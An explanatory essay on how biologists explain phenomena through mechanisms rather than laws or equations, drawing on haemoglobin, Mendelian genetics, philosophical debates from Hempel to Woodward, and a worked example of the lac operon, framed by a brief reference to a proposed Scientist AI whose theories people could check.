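# Mechanistic explanation in biology, and whether a Scientist AI could explain this way instead of with equations

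## What mechanisms, laws and equations are

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon, some regular behaviour or capacity of a system, by describing the parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organized. Many explanations in biology take this form, with no general law and often no equation. This kind of explanation has recently become relevant to the design of artificial intelligence too. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities but pursue no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out the argument for its safety. The AI's designers want people to be able to understand its theories so that they can check them for errors instead of taking them on trust.

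### One phenomenon explained twice

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, picks up oxygen in the lungs, where the oxygen pressure is about 100 mmHg, and releases it in the tissues, where the pressure is about 40 mmHg. *An Origin of Cooperative Oxygen Binding of Human Adult Hemoglobin* points out that such a small difference requires a protein that takes up and releases oxygen sharply when the pressure changes a little. Haemoglobin does this, and plotting its bound oxygen against pressure gives an S-shaped curve, which is the phenomenon to explain.

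In 1910 the physiologist A. V. Hill fitted it with a formula:

Y = Lⁿ / (K + Lⁿ)

Here Y is the fraction of binding sites that hold oxygen, L is the amount of oxygen, K is a constant and n, the Hill coefficient, sets how steep the curve is. Jakubowski, in *Biochemistry*, gives n as 2.8 for haemoglobin. Rearranging the formula gives Y/(1 − Y) = Lⁿ/K. Raising Y from 10% to 90% multiplies the left side by 81. With n at 2.8, this takes just under a fivefold rise in oxygen, compared with an 81-fold rise if n were 1.

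Anyone with the two constants can compute how full of oxygen haemoglobin is at any oxygen pressure. But the formula doesn't describe haemoglobin's parts, and Hill fitted the curves without giving either constant a physical meaning, as Lee (2019) notes in *Bohr equation and the lost allosteric Bohr effects in symmetry*. According to *Cooperativity in Binding Processes*, scientists at the time thought haemoglobin was a single unit with one iron atom. The theory behind the formula later failed, but *The Oxygen Equilibrium of Mammalian Hemoglobin* describes the formula as still much used, decades afterwards, as a convenient summary of the data.

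The mechanism instead describes haemoglobin's parts and how they affect one another. Haemoglobin has four subunits, and each contains a heme, an iron-bearing group that can hold one oxygen molecule. The hemes are too far apart to affect one another directly, so any influence between them has to travel through the protein. *Ligand-Based Regulation of Dynamics and Reactivity of Hemoproteins* describes two shapes the whole molecule can take, a tense state with low affinity for oxygen and a relaxed state with high affinity. In 1970 the crystallographer Max Perutz proposed how the molecule switches between them. On his account, which *Wandering about allostery* retells, a few salt bridges (bonds between oppositely charged groups) stabilize the tense state. When oxygen binds, a change at the iron passes through the protein to the boundary between subunits, where only two arrangements fit. This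 shifts the balance towards the relaxed state, so the remaining hemes take up oxygen more readily.

Someone who knows Perutz's explanation can answer questions that the formula doesn't help with. For instance, a mutation that removes one of the salt bridges should weaken the tense state and make the molecule hold its oxygen more tightly. But nobody could work out from this explanation alone how full haemoglobin is at 40 mmHg. *Valid molecular dynamics simulations of human hemoglobin require a surprisingly large box* also notes that how haemoglobin works at the atomic level is still not fully understood.

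### Explaining by deduction from laws

For several decades of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science would have said that the formula provides the explanation, as long as it is a law. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gave the standard statement of this view, now known as the covering-law or deductive-nomological model. The paper's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. The column then rises because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does.

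Hempel and Oppenheim sorted the statements in this account into two groups. Some report particular conditions: the tube is glass, it contains mercury, it is in hot water. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Explanation then has the form of an argument:

C₁, …, Cₖ (conditions) and L₁, …, Lᵣ (laws), therefore E (the phenomenon)

They set four requirements: E must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include laws the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. Explanation and prediction therefore have the same form and differ only in whether E is already known. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out" doesn't meet this standard, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

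The thermometer story would also count as a mechanism, since it describes parts, what they do and in what order. But Hempel and Oppenheim held that the story explains the result because laws and conditions together entail it, not because it describes the parts and the order of their activities.

A law here has to be more than a true generalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses Hempel's example to show the difference. It is a law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. If every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 were bald, that would be an accident, and it could not explain why any one member is bald. Philosophers have never agreed on exactly what distinguishes laws from accidental generalizations.

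The best-known objection to the model is the flagpole case, which Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, credits to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Light travels in straight lines, so when the sun is at angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and this deduction explains the shadow well enough. But the same law can be rearranged as h = s × tan θ, which lets us deduce the pole's height from its shadow. This second deduction also meets all four requirements, yet hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the pole's height. Salmon suggests this is because the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. In a related case of his, the law is that no man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones takes them, so we can deduce that he will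 not become pregnant, even though the pills make no difference.

These cases show that deduction from laws is not enough for an explanation, but they leave open whether laws are needed at all. Michael Scriven argued that they are not, because we can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that a knee struck the desk, without mentioning any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knee "caused" the inkwell to tip over tacitly asserts a law. A defender of the model can therefore keep the laws and add a condition about causes.

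Bechtel and Abrahamsen took the opposite view in *Explanation* (2005). Their example is the generalization that cells, in respiration, make at most three molecules of ATP, the molecule in which they store energy, for each oxygen consumed. They argue that even if this counts as a law, it only gathers together many cases of the phenomenon. The explanation for the ratio is that the step that forms ATP occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water. Likewise, Hill's formula summarizes a phenomenon that Perutz's salt bridges explain.

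### Three definitions of a mechanism

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as a receptor, and activities are what things do, such as binding. They insist on both because a thing such as penicillin clears up pneumonia through what it does. In their main example, one nerve cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and so change its voltage. Organization covers place as well as timing, since the two cells must lie close together for the molecules to get across. An explanation is incomplete if nobody can name the activity that leads from one stage to the next.

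For Bechtel and Abrahamsen, a mechanism is "a structure performing a function" through its parts, their operations and their organization. Their example is the heart, where chambers contract and relax, valves block the backward flow of blood, and the timing has to be right. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because it draws attention to the part that is acted upon, as when an enzyme operates on another molecule. They also worry that describing mechanisms in terms of start and finish directs attention to simple sequences, even though a mechanism inside a larger one keeps responding to its surroundings. The heart's adjustment to exercise is harder to divide into a beginning and an end than a single heartbeat is.

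Stuart Glennan and Phyllis Illari's minimal definition of a mechanism requires only parts that act and interact, in an arrangement that is "responsible for" the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in its 2024 revision, reports that philosophers have broadly adopted this definition. Because it doesn't require regularity or function, it includes chains of events that happen only once and mechanisms that serve no purpose, such as the one by which a virus produces symptoms.

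Philosophers argued longer about regularity. Roberta Millstein and Robert Skipper objected in 2005 that if a rerun of the history of life would turn out differently, natural selection could not count as a mechanism on Machamer and colleagues' account. The original 2015 text of the *Mechanisms in Science* entry offers a weaker reading, in which "regular" means only that the same conditions would probably produce the same result again.

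The minimal definition is broad but somewhat vague. "Responsible for" covers both a process that ends in a product, as protein synthesis ends in a protein, and a set of parts whose working together is the phenomenon, as with the heart. The definition is still the most practical of the three for someone writing or judging an explanation, because it gives a short list of what to look for: the phenomenon, the parts, what they do, and how they are organized. Organization is easy to neglect, but haemoglobin's S-shaped curve depends on how its subunits fit together. If its four binding sites were identical and independent, their contributions would just add up, and the curve would have n = 1.

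Bechtel and Abrahamsen add a caution that applies under any definition. A mechanism operates in nature whether or not anyone has described it. Scientists explain it with a model, in words, diagrams or equations, and the model can be wrong.

### What "without equations" can mean

The claim that biologists explain without equations could mean that they use no general law, no closed-form equation, or no mathematics at all. The first can be true without the second. Hill's formula, for example, is an equation but hardly a law, since it summarizes one kind of molecule with constants fitted to that molecule. Lamprey haemoglobin works differently, because its molecules join or separate depending on whether they carry oxygen.

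The absence of laws is the most common of the three. Machamer and colleagues hold that universal laws of nature have few if any applications in molecular biology or neurobiology. They note that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Other philosophers disagree about how strictly to define "law". Some mechanisms do involve laws from physics, such as Ohm's law, which describes part of nerve transmission.

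A closed-form equation gives one quantity from others in a finite number of standard operations. Biologists often have equations and still lack one of these. Take a gene whose protein switches the gene off. Let m be the amount of messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene, and p the amount of protein:

dm/dt = a / (1 + (p/K)ⁿ) − b·m

dp/dt = c·m − d·p

The first line gives the rate at which messenger RNA changes, which is production minus decay. The second does the same for protein. The production term in the first line is Hill's formula again, this time for the fraction of sites left empty, so production falls as protein builds up. In general no formula gives p at a chosen time, so a computer has to work forward from the starting amounts in small steps. Equations like these, which describe how the parts of a mechanism change over time, make up a dynamic model.

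Many biological explanations are thoroughly mathematical, though they rest on no general law and have no closed-form solution. Koutroufinis (2021), in *Toward a Logic of the Organism*, describes the models of systems biology as sets of differential equations whose fixed constants researchers measure or fit to data. He objects that in a living organism these supposed constants can vary by orders of magnitude. If he is right, a dynamic model may fit a cell under the conditions of one experiment and fail under others, which is another reason not to treat its equations as laws.

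Some explanations use no mathematics. Examples are the account of the heart above and the textbook account of DNA replication, in which the double helix unwinds and matching bases attach to the exposed strands. Words and a diagram are enough for these because the question is how the process works. Words and a diagram explain less about the gene that switches itself off. They can show that the protein limits its own production, but not whether its level settles smoothly or overshoots first, which depends on the system's numerical values.

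### Interventions and causal graphs

The flagpole case depended on the difference between causing something and merely being a reliable sign of it. An intervention, which is a change made to one variable from outside, can tell them apart by showing what else changes. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow, say by holding up a board beside the top of the pole, leaves the pole as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* stresses that an intervention need not involve human action, so a chance mutation can serve as well as a deliberate one.

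A causal graph records such facts as a diagram of variables and arrows, in which an arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. Another of Salmon's examples supplies three variables: the state of the atmosphere, the reading on a barometer, and a storm. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the reading and also brings on the storm, so the graph is

barometer ← atmosphere → storm

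Suppose that pressure falls sharply on one day in ten, that a storm follows every such fall and comes at no other time, and that the barometer is always accurate. When the reading drops by itself, the probability of a storm is 1. If someone instead pushes the needle down by hand on a randomly chosen day, the push overrides the atmosphere's effect on the barometer. The reading no longer depends on the weather, so the probability of a storm is 0.1, the same as on any randomly chosen day. Biologists see the same pattern when one regulator switches on two genes. The activity of the two genes rises and falls together, but deleting one doesn't change the activity of the other.

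Observation alone may not reveal which graph is correct. If the barometer acted on the atmosphere and the atmosphere acted on the storm, the correlations among the three could be exactly the same as with a common cause. Pushing the needle would distinguish the two hypotheses, because it would bring on a storm only if the chain were correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts the effects of interventions as well as which variables will go together when nobody intervenes. *Causal Inference* (2025) counts graphs as one of three main frameworks, along with structural equations and potential outcomes, and finds that the three often lead to compatible conclusions.

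A causal graph contains less information than a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues argue that in any scheme of the form A → B → C, the explanation lies in the activities the arrows stand for. For example, an arrow from atmosphere to barometer is correct whether the air presses on a pool of mercury or squeezes a sealed metal box, but someone repairing the barometer would need to know which.

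## Deciding whether to look for a law or a mechanism

A biologist who has found a regular phenomenon can look for a general rule that covers it and many similar cases, or for the parts that produce it. Looking for a law makes sense only if there are laws to find, and the philosopher John Beatty argued in 1995 that biology has none of its own.

### Beatty's argument

Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, sorts generalizations about living things into two groups. Some belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from these plus some starting conditions. Organisms obey Newton's laws of motion, for instance, but nobody calls those laws biological. The rest, he argues, describe outcomes of evolution that could have been different.

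The wording of a generalization can decide which group it belongs to. The Krebs cycle is a ring of eight reactions that most oxygen-using organisms rely on to get energy from food. The claim that certain enzymes, at certain temperatures, turn each compound in the ring into the next is a matter of chemistry. But the claim that oxygen-using organisms run this cycle depends on evolutionary history, because that history determined which organisms can make the enzymes. This second claim also has exceptions, since some organisms bypass two of the steps through the glyoxylate shunt.

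Beatty, like Hempel, holds that a generalization must be more than true to count as a law. Suppose that no solid ball of gold anywhere is 100 metres across, and no ball of uranium-235 is either. Uranium-235 can't form such a ball, because a chain reaction would start long before it grew that large. Nothing we know about gold rules out a ball of that size, so only the generalization about uranium is a candidate for a law.

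Evolution doesn't rule out the alternatives in this way. Selection can make a trait common and later, when conditions change, make it rare again. Evolution can also reach different results from the same starting point under the same selection pressures, because mutations arise by chance and organisms can often meet one need in several ways. Beatty uses Darwin's example of orchids, which descend from a common ancestor and all needed insects to carry their pollen. In different species, different parts of the flower evolved to attract or trap the insects. Even a biological generalization with no exceptions would therefore be true only because of how evolution happened to go, and Beatty concludes that it would not be a law.

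### Mendel's rule and the genes that break it

Beatty's main test case is the rule of equal segregation, which Gregor Mendel inferred from crossing peas. Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and the copies may be different variants, or alleles. According to the rule, half of an organism's gametes (its eggs or sperm) carry one copy and half carry the other.

The mechanism behind Mendel's rule is that when a cell divides to make gametes, the two chromosomes of each pair move to opposite ends, so each gamete gets one of them. But some genes bias this process. In maize plants with one normal and one abnormal copy of chromosome 10, the abnormal copy ends up in roughly 70% of the eggs because it tends to move to the position where the egg will form. A male mouse with one copy of the t-allele makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, but the sperm without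 it swim poorly, so often more than 90% of his offspring inherit the allele. The t-allele breaks Mendel's rule only if the rule is about the sperm that work rather than all the sperm.

A gene like this can spread even if it does the organism no good. Let q be the frequency of such an allele in a population that mates at random, and let k be the fraction of gametes that receive it from a parent with one copy. In the next generation its frequency is

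q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q)k

If k is ½, as Mendel's rule requires, this reduces to q′ = q, so the allele's frequency doesn't change. If k is 0.9 in both sexes, the allele goes from 10% of the population's gene copies to 17% in one generation and 29% in the next. The t-allele also does harm, including the sterility that Mitchell mentions in *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (2000), and this has kept it from taking over.

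Beatty concludes that Mendel's rule is strictly false as a claim about all sexual organisms. Where it holds, it holds because evolution made equal segregation common, and evolution could undo this. He reports that many evolutionary biologists find it easier to imagine conditions that would favour unequal segregation than equal segregation.

### Conditional laws

Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, replies that behind every contingent rule we should expect to find another that is not contingent on the same events. Let P be "this organism reproduces sexually" and Q be "its gametes divide equally". Let I be the conditions that led to equal segregation, such as which variants existed in ancestral populations and how well each survived and reproduced. Then consider

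If I holds at one time, then [if P then Q] holds afterwards.

The rule in brackets depends on I. That doesn't mean the whole statement depends on anything, so the whole statement could be a law.

Beatty had already considered a version of this reply and objected that the same conditions can lead to different results. His example was Bergmann's rule, that warm-blooded animals of a given species tend to be larger in colder climates. A common explanation is that a large body has less surface for its volume and so loses heat more slowly. But thicker fur and burrowing also keep heat in, which is why the rule has many exceptions. Sober allows his conditional laws to be probabilistic, which partly answers the objection, since such a law could give each possible outcome a probability. Some evidence also suggests that evolution repeats itself. Franklin-Hall (2018), in *Pregnancy and the Possibility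 of Biological Laws*, answers Beatty with generalizations that appear to hold, with exceptions, across lineages with pregnancy, which has evolved independently as many as 140 times.

Even if Sober is right, his laws are of limited use to someone deciding what to look for. The condition in each law would have to include so much about ancestral populations that the law might cover only one case. Beatty also considers laws of the form "any organism with these genes in this environment will develop this trait". To keep further evolution from making such a law false, a biologist would have to keep adding detail about the reactions between gene and trait, which would bring the law closer and closer to plain chemistry.

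Sober also accepts that some of his laws are mathematical truths, such as Fisher's theorem, which equates the rate at which a population's fitness rises with its additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. He and Beatty agree that evolution has no empirical laws but disagree about whether a law has to be empirical.

### Stability and invariance

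Mitchell rejects the choice between law and accident. The fixed acceleration in Galileo's law of free fall depends on the mass of the Earth, which could also have been different. She argues that physics and biology differ in how stable the conditions behind their generalizations are. The conservation of mass-energy is near the stable end of her scale. The philosophers' stock example that all the coins in Nelson Goodman's pocket are copper is at the other end, because anyone could make it false by adding a different coin. Mendel's rule is in between. Generalizations also differ in strength, from those that allow only one outcome to those that make an outcome slightly more likely.

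On this view, a biologist can use Mendel's rule much as an engineer uses Galileo's law, but has to know more to use it safely. The engineer can take the mass of the Earth for granted, while a geneticist who applies Mendel's rule to an unfamiliar gene should first find out whether anything biases its inheritance.

*Law and Explanation in Biology* (Woodward, 2001) agrees that generalizations differ by degree but argues that stability alone doesn't make them explanatory. Every region of space has background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and this fact is very stable. But warming one region would not warm the others, so the temperature of one region doesn't explain the temperature of another. Both temperatures have a common cause in the early universe, much as a falling barometer and a storm have a common cause in the atmosphere.

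For Woodward, a generalization explains only if it is invariant, meaning that it would stay true under at least some interventions on its variables. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched so far that it deforms or breaks. Within that range the relation explains the force, though a generalization that held under more interventions would explain it more deeply.

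Woodward shows how this works for Mendel's rule with a harmful recessive allele, one that reduces fitness only in individuals with two copies. If q is the allele's frequency, p = 1 − q, and s is the fraction by which two copies reduce fitness, then under random mating the frequency changes in one generation by

Δq = −s·p·q² / (1 − s·q²)

If q is 0.5 and s is 0.2, the frequency falls by about 0.026. Doubling s makes it fall by about 0.056. If q is only 0.1 and s is 0.2, the frequency falls by just 0.0018, because few individuals have two copies of the allele. The formula explains the change because it shows how the result would differ if q or s were different. It can do this only if Mendel's rule still holds in that population when q and s change. The rule usually does hold, since making an allele rarer doesn't alter how cells divide. Exceptions in other populations don't affect the explanation,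 and neither does the fact that evolution could have gone differently.

Waters distinguishes two kinds of generalization. One describes how widely something occurs, such as the claim that arteries contain more elastin, a stretchy protein, than other blood vessels. The other describes what a thing does, such as the claim that vessels rich in elastin expand when the amount of fluid in them rises. Beatty's argument applies most clearly to the first kind. The claim about expansion can be true even if few animals have such vessels, and someone who wants to explain or treat high blood pressure needs claims of this kind. Beatty might well call them physics or chemistry, but they would explain just as much.

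Woodward's test is also one that a laboratory can carry out, since a biologist can change one variable and see whether the relation holds.

### Whether mechanisms can replace laws

Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, argues that biological explanations can't describe mechanisms and leave out laws altogether, even if strict laws are rare in biology. By "law" he means what Mitchell does, a generalization stable and strong enough to help people predict, explain or manipulate something. Such a law can be quite weak. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied with cleaner water. Most houses with the polluted water had no deaths, but the difference was still a good reason to change the supply.

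Leuridan argues that a mechanism must behave with some regularity as a whole, or there would be no stable phenomenon to explain. Its parts must also behave with some regularity, since parts that all acted at random would be very unlikely to produce a regular result. An adequate model of the mechanism must describe both regularities, so it must contain laws in the weak sense of descriptions of regularities. But he argues that laws don't depend on mechanisms in the same way, because there could be regularities with no mechanism beneath them. People can also establish a regularity without knowing its mechanism, as when a randomized trial shows that a drug works.

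Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, reply to Leuridan that nobody had denied that biologists need generalizations. They accept that the mechanisms he has in mind produce regular behaviour, but say this is true only because he defines them that way. Other mechanisms operate only once, such as the chain of events that first brought AIDS to South Korea. They add that his argument about random parts shows only that a regular result would be unlikely, not impossible.

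They also describe mechanisms that usually fail. For example, the mechanism that releases neurotransmitter, the chemical signal between nerve cells, works about one time in ten. This is a weaker counterexample, since a steady success rate of 10% is itself a regularity in Leuridan's sense. Chains of events that happen only once are better counterexamples, and they count as mechanisms on the minimal definition that most philosophers now accept. But most explanations in biology concern things that happen repeatedly, and both sides agree that explaining these requires generalizations.

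Craver and Kaiser are more persuasive about what mechanisms add. Suppose a biologist finds a regularity in fruit flies and wants to know whether it holds in mice. Calling it stable doesn't help, because the biologist doesn't know whether it is stable enough to hold in mice. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who studied heredity in fruit flies in the early twentieth century, had reason to expect his results to apply more widely, because other organisms probably had similar machinery for passing on their chromosomes. Craver and Kaiser recommend the philosopher Daniel Steel's method of comparing the mechanisms in the two species at the stages where they are most likely to differ. The fewer important differences there are, the safer it is to carry the result over.

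Andersen writes in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities* that "regularities are what laws describe and what mechanisms explain." The search for a mechanism therefore often starts with a stable regularity. Mendel's ratios, for example, came first, and the behaviour of chromosomes later explained both the ratios and many of the exceptions.

### Where biology has compact equations

Some regularities in biology can be written in one line of algebra, unlike the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the nerve impulse, which usually take a computer to solve. Four well-known examples hold for quite different reasons.

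**The Hardy-Weinberg rule** gives the frequencies of genotypes, the combinations of alleles that individuals have. If alleles A and a have frequencies p and q, random mating amounts to drawing two alleles at random, so the genotypes AA, Aa and aa have frequencies

p², 2pq and q²

All the gametes of AA individuals carry A, and by Mendel's rule so do half the gametes of Aa individuals. The frequency of A in the next generation is therefore p² + pq = p, the same as before. In populations of northern European descent, about 1 baby in 2,500 has cystic fibrosis, which requires two faulty copies of a gene. So q² is 1/2,500, q is 1/50, and 2pq is about 0.039. About 1 person in 25 is therefore a carrier, with one faulty copy.

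The rule assumes random mating, a large population and equal segregation, with no selection, migration or mutation. It follows mathematically from these assumptions, so a mismatch with the data must mean that an assumption is false or the data are wrong. Inbreeding, for instance, leaves fewer Aa individuals than the rule predicts. Geneticists therefore use mismatches to detect inbreeding or laboratory errors.

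**The Michaelis-Menten equation** gives the rate v at which an enzyme converts a substrate, the substance it acts on, when the substrate's concentration is S:

v = Vmax·S / (Km + S)

Here Vmax is the highest possible rate and Km is the substrate concentration at which the rate is half of Vmax. The curve has the same shape as Hill's formula with n = 1. Unlike Hill's formula, the equation follows from a simple mechanism, in which the enzyme binds the substrate and then either releases it or turns it into product. The derivation assumes that the amount of bound enzyme stays steady and that there is much more substrate than enzyme. The mechanism gives the constants a physical meaning. For example, Vmax is proportional to the amount of enzyme, so doubling the enzyme doubles the rate.

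The equation describes many enzymes well in a test tube, before much product has built up. It fails for enzymes whose binding sites affect one another, as haemoglobin's do, and for enzymes that slow down when there is too much substrate. It can also fail inside cells, where an enzyme may be as plentiful as its substrate. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, since more complicated sequences of steps can give the same curve.

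**Bacterial growth laws** relate how fast bacteria grow to what they are made of. The best known concerns ribosomes, the structures that make protein. Let λ be the growth rate, φ the share of the cell's protein that is in ribosomes, and φ₀ the part of that share that is inactive:

λ = k(φ − φ₀)

A cell must make protein to grow, so if each active ribosome works at a constant speed, which sets k, growth is proportional to the number of active ribosomes. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the relation holds well when researchers vary the quality of the food and let growth settle to a steady rate. It breaks down when cells are starving or have just moved to different food, and during very slow growth, when the ribosomes slow down.

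The growth law also shows why the kind of intervention matters. Poorer food slows the bacteria's growth and lowers their share of ribosomes. The antibiotic chloramphenicol also slows growth but raises the share of ribosomes, because the drug blocks ribosomes, which lowers k, and the cell responds by making more of them. Someone who knew only the line fitted to different foods would wrongly expect the share to fall.

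**The three-quarter power rule**, or Kleiber's law, is the most disputed of the four. Mitchell lists it among the generalizations that biologists themselves call laws. It relates an animal's metabolic rate B, the rate at which it uses energy, to its body mass M:

B = a·M^(3/4)

By this rule, an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses 1,000 times as much energy. An older argument, that animals lose heat through their surface, gives an exponent of two-thirds, which makes the figure only about 460 times. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the three-quarters exponent from the way vessels branch to supply a body. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour adjusted the data on mammals for differences in body temperature, among other things, and found an exponent close to two-thirds. Later work on mammals found that the points on a logarithmic plot follow a slight curve,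 in which case no single exponent is right.

The rule is a useful rough summary across species from mice to elephants, whichever exponent is correct. It is a poor guide to any one species, which may be well off the line, and it doesn't predict how a mouse's metabolism changes if the mouse gets fat. In Woodward's terms, comparing species doesn't show that the relation is invariant under any intervention on body mass.

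### Criteria for choosing

The choice depends partly on how many systems the answer has to cover. A biologist comparing energy use in hundreds of species needs a rule that leaves out most of their differences, rather than a detailed mechanism for one species. For a single kind of cell, or an event that happened once, a mechanism is usually the better goal. Between these extremes, asking what share of cases an account covers is more realistic than asking whether it is universal. Beatty observes that many disputes in biology are already about this share. Molecular geneticists, for instance, know that genes are regulated in different ways, but argue about how many are regulated like the *lac* operon, a group of bacterial genes for digesting milk sugar.

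The choice also depends on how stable the relation is. A researcher can check this by listing the conditions it depends on and asking whether they will still hold where the answer will be used. An equation fitted to past data may be enough if they will. If they might not, finding the mechanism is worth the extra work because it can show which changes will matter, as it does for bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

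The choice also depends on whether the reader wants to predict a quantity or to know what to change. Craver and Kaiser give the example of a car's fuel gauge, which a driver can use to predict when the car will stop, although breaking the gauge won't make the car go further. An equation can help with both tasks if its variables represent causes, as the amount of enzyme does in the Michaelis-Menten equation.

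The same disease can call for both a law and a mechanism. Someone planning a screening programme for cystic fibrosis needs to know how many carriers to expect, and the Hardy-Weinberg rule gives a good estimate from the number of affected babies. The rule is no help in designing a treatment. For that, researchers had to learn that the faulty gene encodes a channel that lets chloride out of cells, and that some mutations leave the channel in place but mostly shut. They then developed a drug that holds it open.

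## Writing a mechanistic explanation and choosing its level of detail

Explaining with a mechanism requires stating the phenomenon, dividing the system into parts, saying what each part does, and giving their order and arrangement. An explanation can go wrong at any of these steps and still read smoothly.

### The steps and their pitfalls

A mechanistic explanation starts with the phenomenon to be explained, because that determines which parts matter. Abdin, Jacob and Kästner (2020), in *Disambiguating "Mechanisms" in Pharmacy*, point out that pharmacologists use "mechanism of action" for two different things. One account of spironolactone, a drug for high blood pressure, follows it through the body. Its level in the blood peaks after 2.6 to 4.3 hours, the liver breaks it down, and it leaves in urine and bile. The other account follows the drug's effects. Spironolactone keeps the hormone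 aldosterone from binding to receptors in the kidney, so kidney cells make fewer sodium channels and pumps, and the body retains less salt and water. The first account can be accurate and still not explain why blood pressure falls.

A phenomenon can also be a steady state rather than a product or an activity, a distinction Abdin and colleagues take from the philosophers Carl Craver and Lindley Darden. For example, an account of how the body keeps its temperature steady has to cover what happens when the temperature rises and when it falls.

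Dividing a system into parts means leaving out some of its contents. Couch (2023), in *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism*, distinguishes working components from things that are merely present, such as a chemical that enters a nerve cell without affecting its signals. Writers can also leave out too much. Machamer and colleagues count acidity and available energy among the conditions a mechanism needs at the start, though textbooks often omit them. This matters little unless someone is trying to reproduce the process in a test tube.

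Each part then needs a verb, and a vague verb can hide a gap in the explanation. For example, a protein that "regulates" a gene might stop the cell from copying the gene into messenger RNA, or it might destroy the messenger RNA afterwards. "Regulates" doesn't even specify whether the gene's output goes up or down. Craver calls such words filler terms and gives "activate", "inhibit" and "process" as examples. Machamer and colleagues make a similar point about "cause" and "interact".

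Their account of the sodium channel in a nerve cell is a better description than "voltage activates the channel," which would be filler. In it, a spreading positive charge repels a positively charged helix in the channel protein. The helix turns, the protein bends, and a pore opens that lets sodium ions into the cell.

A general verb is fine if it stands for details that are already known. "Transcription", for example, is shorthand for a long series of reactions that biologists have worked out. Every explanation has to stop somewhere, and Machamer and colleagues observe that molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds, without going on to quantum mechanics. A writer can check a verb by asking whether anyone in the field could replace it with something more specific. If nobody could, the writer should say that this step is unknown.

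The result also depends on how the parts are organized, so the writer has to say where the parts are, which acts first, and whether the steps form a line, a branch or a cycle.

When nobody knows what connects one step to the next, it is better to write "by an unknown route" than to draw an arrow like all the others. *The product guides the process*, by Darden, Pal and colleagues, uses diagrams of disease mechanisms that mark what is not yet known, so researchers can see where more work is needed.

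### A worked example: the *lac* operon

In 1940 Jacques Monod discovered that bacteria can grow in two phases with a pause in between. *Diauxic Inhibition* describes this discovery as an important source of the research that later won him a Nobel Prize. When *E. coli* has both glucose and lactose, it uses up the glucose first, then pauses while it makes the proteins it needs to use lactose. It is better to state the phenomenon as "*E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzyme β-galactosidase only when lactose is present and glucose is absent" than as "*E. coli* adapts to its food", which is too vague. The amount of enzyme can rise about a thousandfold.

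These are the main parts of the mechanism:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| *lacZ* | Gene for β-galactosidase, which splits lactose and turns some of it into a related sugar, allolactose |
| *lacY* | Gene for permease, a protein that carries lactose into the cell |
| Promoter | Stretch of DNA where RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, attaches |
| Operator | Stretch of DNA overlapping the promoter, where the repressor binds |
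| *lacI* | Gene for the repressor, a protein that blocks RNA polymerase when it sits on the operator |
| CAP | Protein that, together with the small molecule cyclic AMP, helps RNA polymerase attach |

The operon also contains the gene *lacA*, but *E. coli* can grow on lactose without it, so *lacA* is not a working component of this mechanism.

When there is no lactose, the repressor binds to the operator and blocks transcription. When lactose enters the cell, β-galactosidase turns some of it into allolactose. Allolactose binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor lets go of the DNA. RNA polymerase can then copy the genes, and the cell makes more permease and more β-galactosidase. The extra permease brings in more lactose. *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* attributes the operon's rapid activation to this loop. Once the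 lactose is gone, the allolactose runs out and the repressor binds to the operator again.

This account seems to have a gap at the start. Lactose needs permease to enter the cell and β-galactosidase to become allolactose, but the genes for both are switched off. However, the repressor occasionally falls off the operator, so even an "off" cell contains a few molecules of each protein. A writer who said only that "lactose activates the operon" might never have noticed the gap.

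Glucose also controls the operon. Schwartz and Beckwith, in *Mutants Missing a Factor Necessary for the Expression of Catabolite-Sensitive Operons*, treat this control as separate from the repressor. Textbooks usually explain it through CAP: glucose lowers the level of cyclic AMP, and without cyclic AMP, CAP can't help RNA polymerase attach. But in 1996 Toshifumi Inada and colleagues found about as much cyclic AMP in cells growing on glucose as in those growing on lactose. They also found that glucose no longer reduced the operon's expression in cells without a working repressor. These results suggest that glucose acts mainly by keeping lactose out. While the cell is taking up glucose, a protein from the glucose transport system blocks the permease.

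| Glucose | Lactose | Operon | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
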